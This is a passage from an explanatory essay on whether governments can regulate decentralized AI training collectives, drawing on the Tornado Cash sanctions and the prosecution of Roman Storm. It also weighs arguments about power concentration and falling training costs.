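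Cutting payments to one subnet would do less damage. Bittensor's triumvirate could do this, but no AI law requires it to act at a regulator's request. Action against tokens would also have no effect on a run with unpaid contributors.

### Tornado Cash

American authorities have tried to shut down Tornado Cash, software that nobody operates. It is a crypto mixer, which hides where money came from. Users pay fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to a new address, so outsiders cannot easily match the two payments. The mixer runs as smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020, the developers gave up control of the main contracts, and since then nobody has been able to change them or switch them off.

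The Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, accusing it of laundering money for North Korean hackers among others. Its contracts kept running, but Americans could no longer legally use it, even for ordinary privacy. Companies that had only provided services around it also acted, including GitHub, the main site for sharing software, which took down the code and suspended the developers' accounts. GitHub restored the code the next month after the Treasury explained that publishing it was allowed.

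Six Tornado Cash users sued in Van Loon v. Treasury, with funding from the crypto exchange Coinbase. The Treasury had imposed the sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users. It reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody owned the unchangeable smart contracts because nobody could keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reported.

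The ruling would protect much less of a training run than it did of Tornado Cash. GPUs, storage accounts and tokens all have owners, and the organizers of Covenant-72B changed its software. Published weights are closer to the unchangeable contracts, since nobody can stop people who have a copy from using it. The same law exempts "informational materials" from its sanctions, and a court might decide that these include model weights. Sanctions would thus be weakest against a finished open model, which is also the hardest thing to recall. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a court elsewhere could disagree.

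Prosecutors also charged the developers. A Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In New York, prosecutors accused his co-founder Roman Storm of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a crypto advocacy group that supports his case.

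Storm has asked the judge to acquit him, and his lawyers have cited the Cox ruling. In late August 2026, with that request still undecided, the judge set a retrial on the other two charges for April 26, 2027. Those charges carry a maximum sentence of 40 years, according to The Block. The sanctions charge rests on the claim that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. He could therefore go to prison for violating sanctions that the Fifth Circuit later found the Treasury had no power to impose.

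Prosecutors did not charge everyone who earned money from the system. Court documents showed that Chainalysis, which helped the government trace the transactions, had collected fees in 2022 for helping users withdraw funds. Storm calls this a double standard. In a training collective, the organizers would likewise be more exposed to prosecution than the many people who earn money by supplying GPUs or checking work.

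The DeFi Education Fund warned the court that upholding Storm's conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code others misuse. In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions. The government replies that Storm did more than write code, because he ran a business and profited from it. The distinction matters for AI projects, whose staff often write the software, start the runs and hold the tokens.

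The organizers of a training run would be harder to prosecute, because no law makes it a crime to train a model without a license, as one does for transmitting money. Prosecutors would have to show that the organizers broke some other law, for example by knowingly helping particular criminals. Even a conviction would leave the model's weights in circulation, just as the charges against Storm left Tornado Cash running.

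### Whether to intervene

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit the scale of models that regulation can affect, to the extent that enforcement depends on training happening in large data centers. This is a serious problem for treaty proposals that rely on counting chips at known sites. It matters less for the laws of the EU, California and New York as long as a developer can be found, because they place duties on the developer wherever the GPUs are. Governments that want to enforce those laws against collectives therefore have good reason to keep organizers identifiable, which burdens uninvolved users much less than controls on chips or cloud services.

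Others think governments can leave collectives alone for now because their models are so far behind the strongest ones. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad, but they write that intervention may be unnecessary if it stays well behind the strongest models and defenses against misuse improve enough. At present, the weights of collective models add little danger because stronger open models can already be downloaded.

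The collectives' lag behind the leading companies is only a temporary protection, though. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in five years, well within a collective's means. A dangerous model would still be dangerous after the leading companies had moved on to better ones, unless defenses had improved. This is a better argument for preparing now than for restricting today's runs.

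Jack Clark, whose company Anthropic is among those that collectives hope to challenge, makes the political case for decentralized training in Import AI. He writes that it could shift the frontier of AI from a few companies with enormous amounts of compute to a "larger federated collective", though he considers Covenant-72B a long way from that. He thinks models from collectives may become common on phones and other personal devices, with the strongest models still running in the big companies' data centers.

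The best objection to Clark's view is that contributors supply the hardware but still don't make the main decisions. Covenant AI made those decisions in a run that anyone could join. If that pattern continues, power will pass from a few very large companies to some smaller ones, which would increase competition without giving contributors control.

Supporters also value collectives as insurance. If governments or companies restricted access to the best models, people could train their own, and no company could later withdraw them. Prime Intellect's founders, who have a financial interest in the idea, say in The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI* that they aim to make computing power and AI widely accessible. Kryś and colleagues, who have no stake in these companies, also list reducing concentrated power as a possible benefit, along with training on private data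 that never leaves its owner. Kembery warns that excessive regulation could concentrate power.

An opinion piece in Fair Observer adds that decentralized training has overcome a series of technical objections and is catching up with the big data centers. Its optimism about speed relies on Epoch AI's long-run growth rate, but the largest runs have recently fallen well short of that rate.

The argument about withdrawn access is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on speed. Publishing weights from an ordinary cluster, as Marin's developers do, gives users the same protection and leaves somebody to question about the model. But such projects need a donor or a company willing to pay, and a government can put pressure on either. A collective can better withstand that pressure, but for the same reason it would be harder to stop if its model proved dangerous. Whether the protection is worth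 the risk depends on how likely access is to be withdrawn and how likely a collective's model is to be dangerous. So far, no collective has trained a model strong enough to test this.
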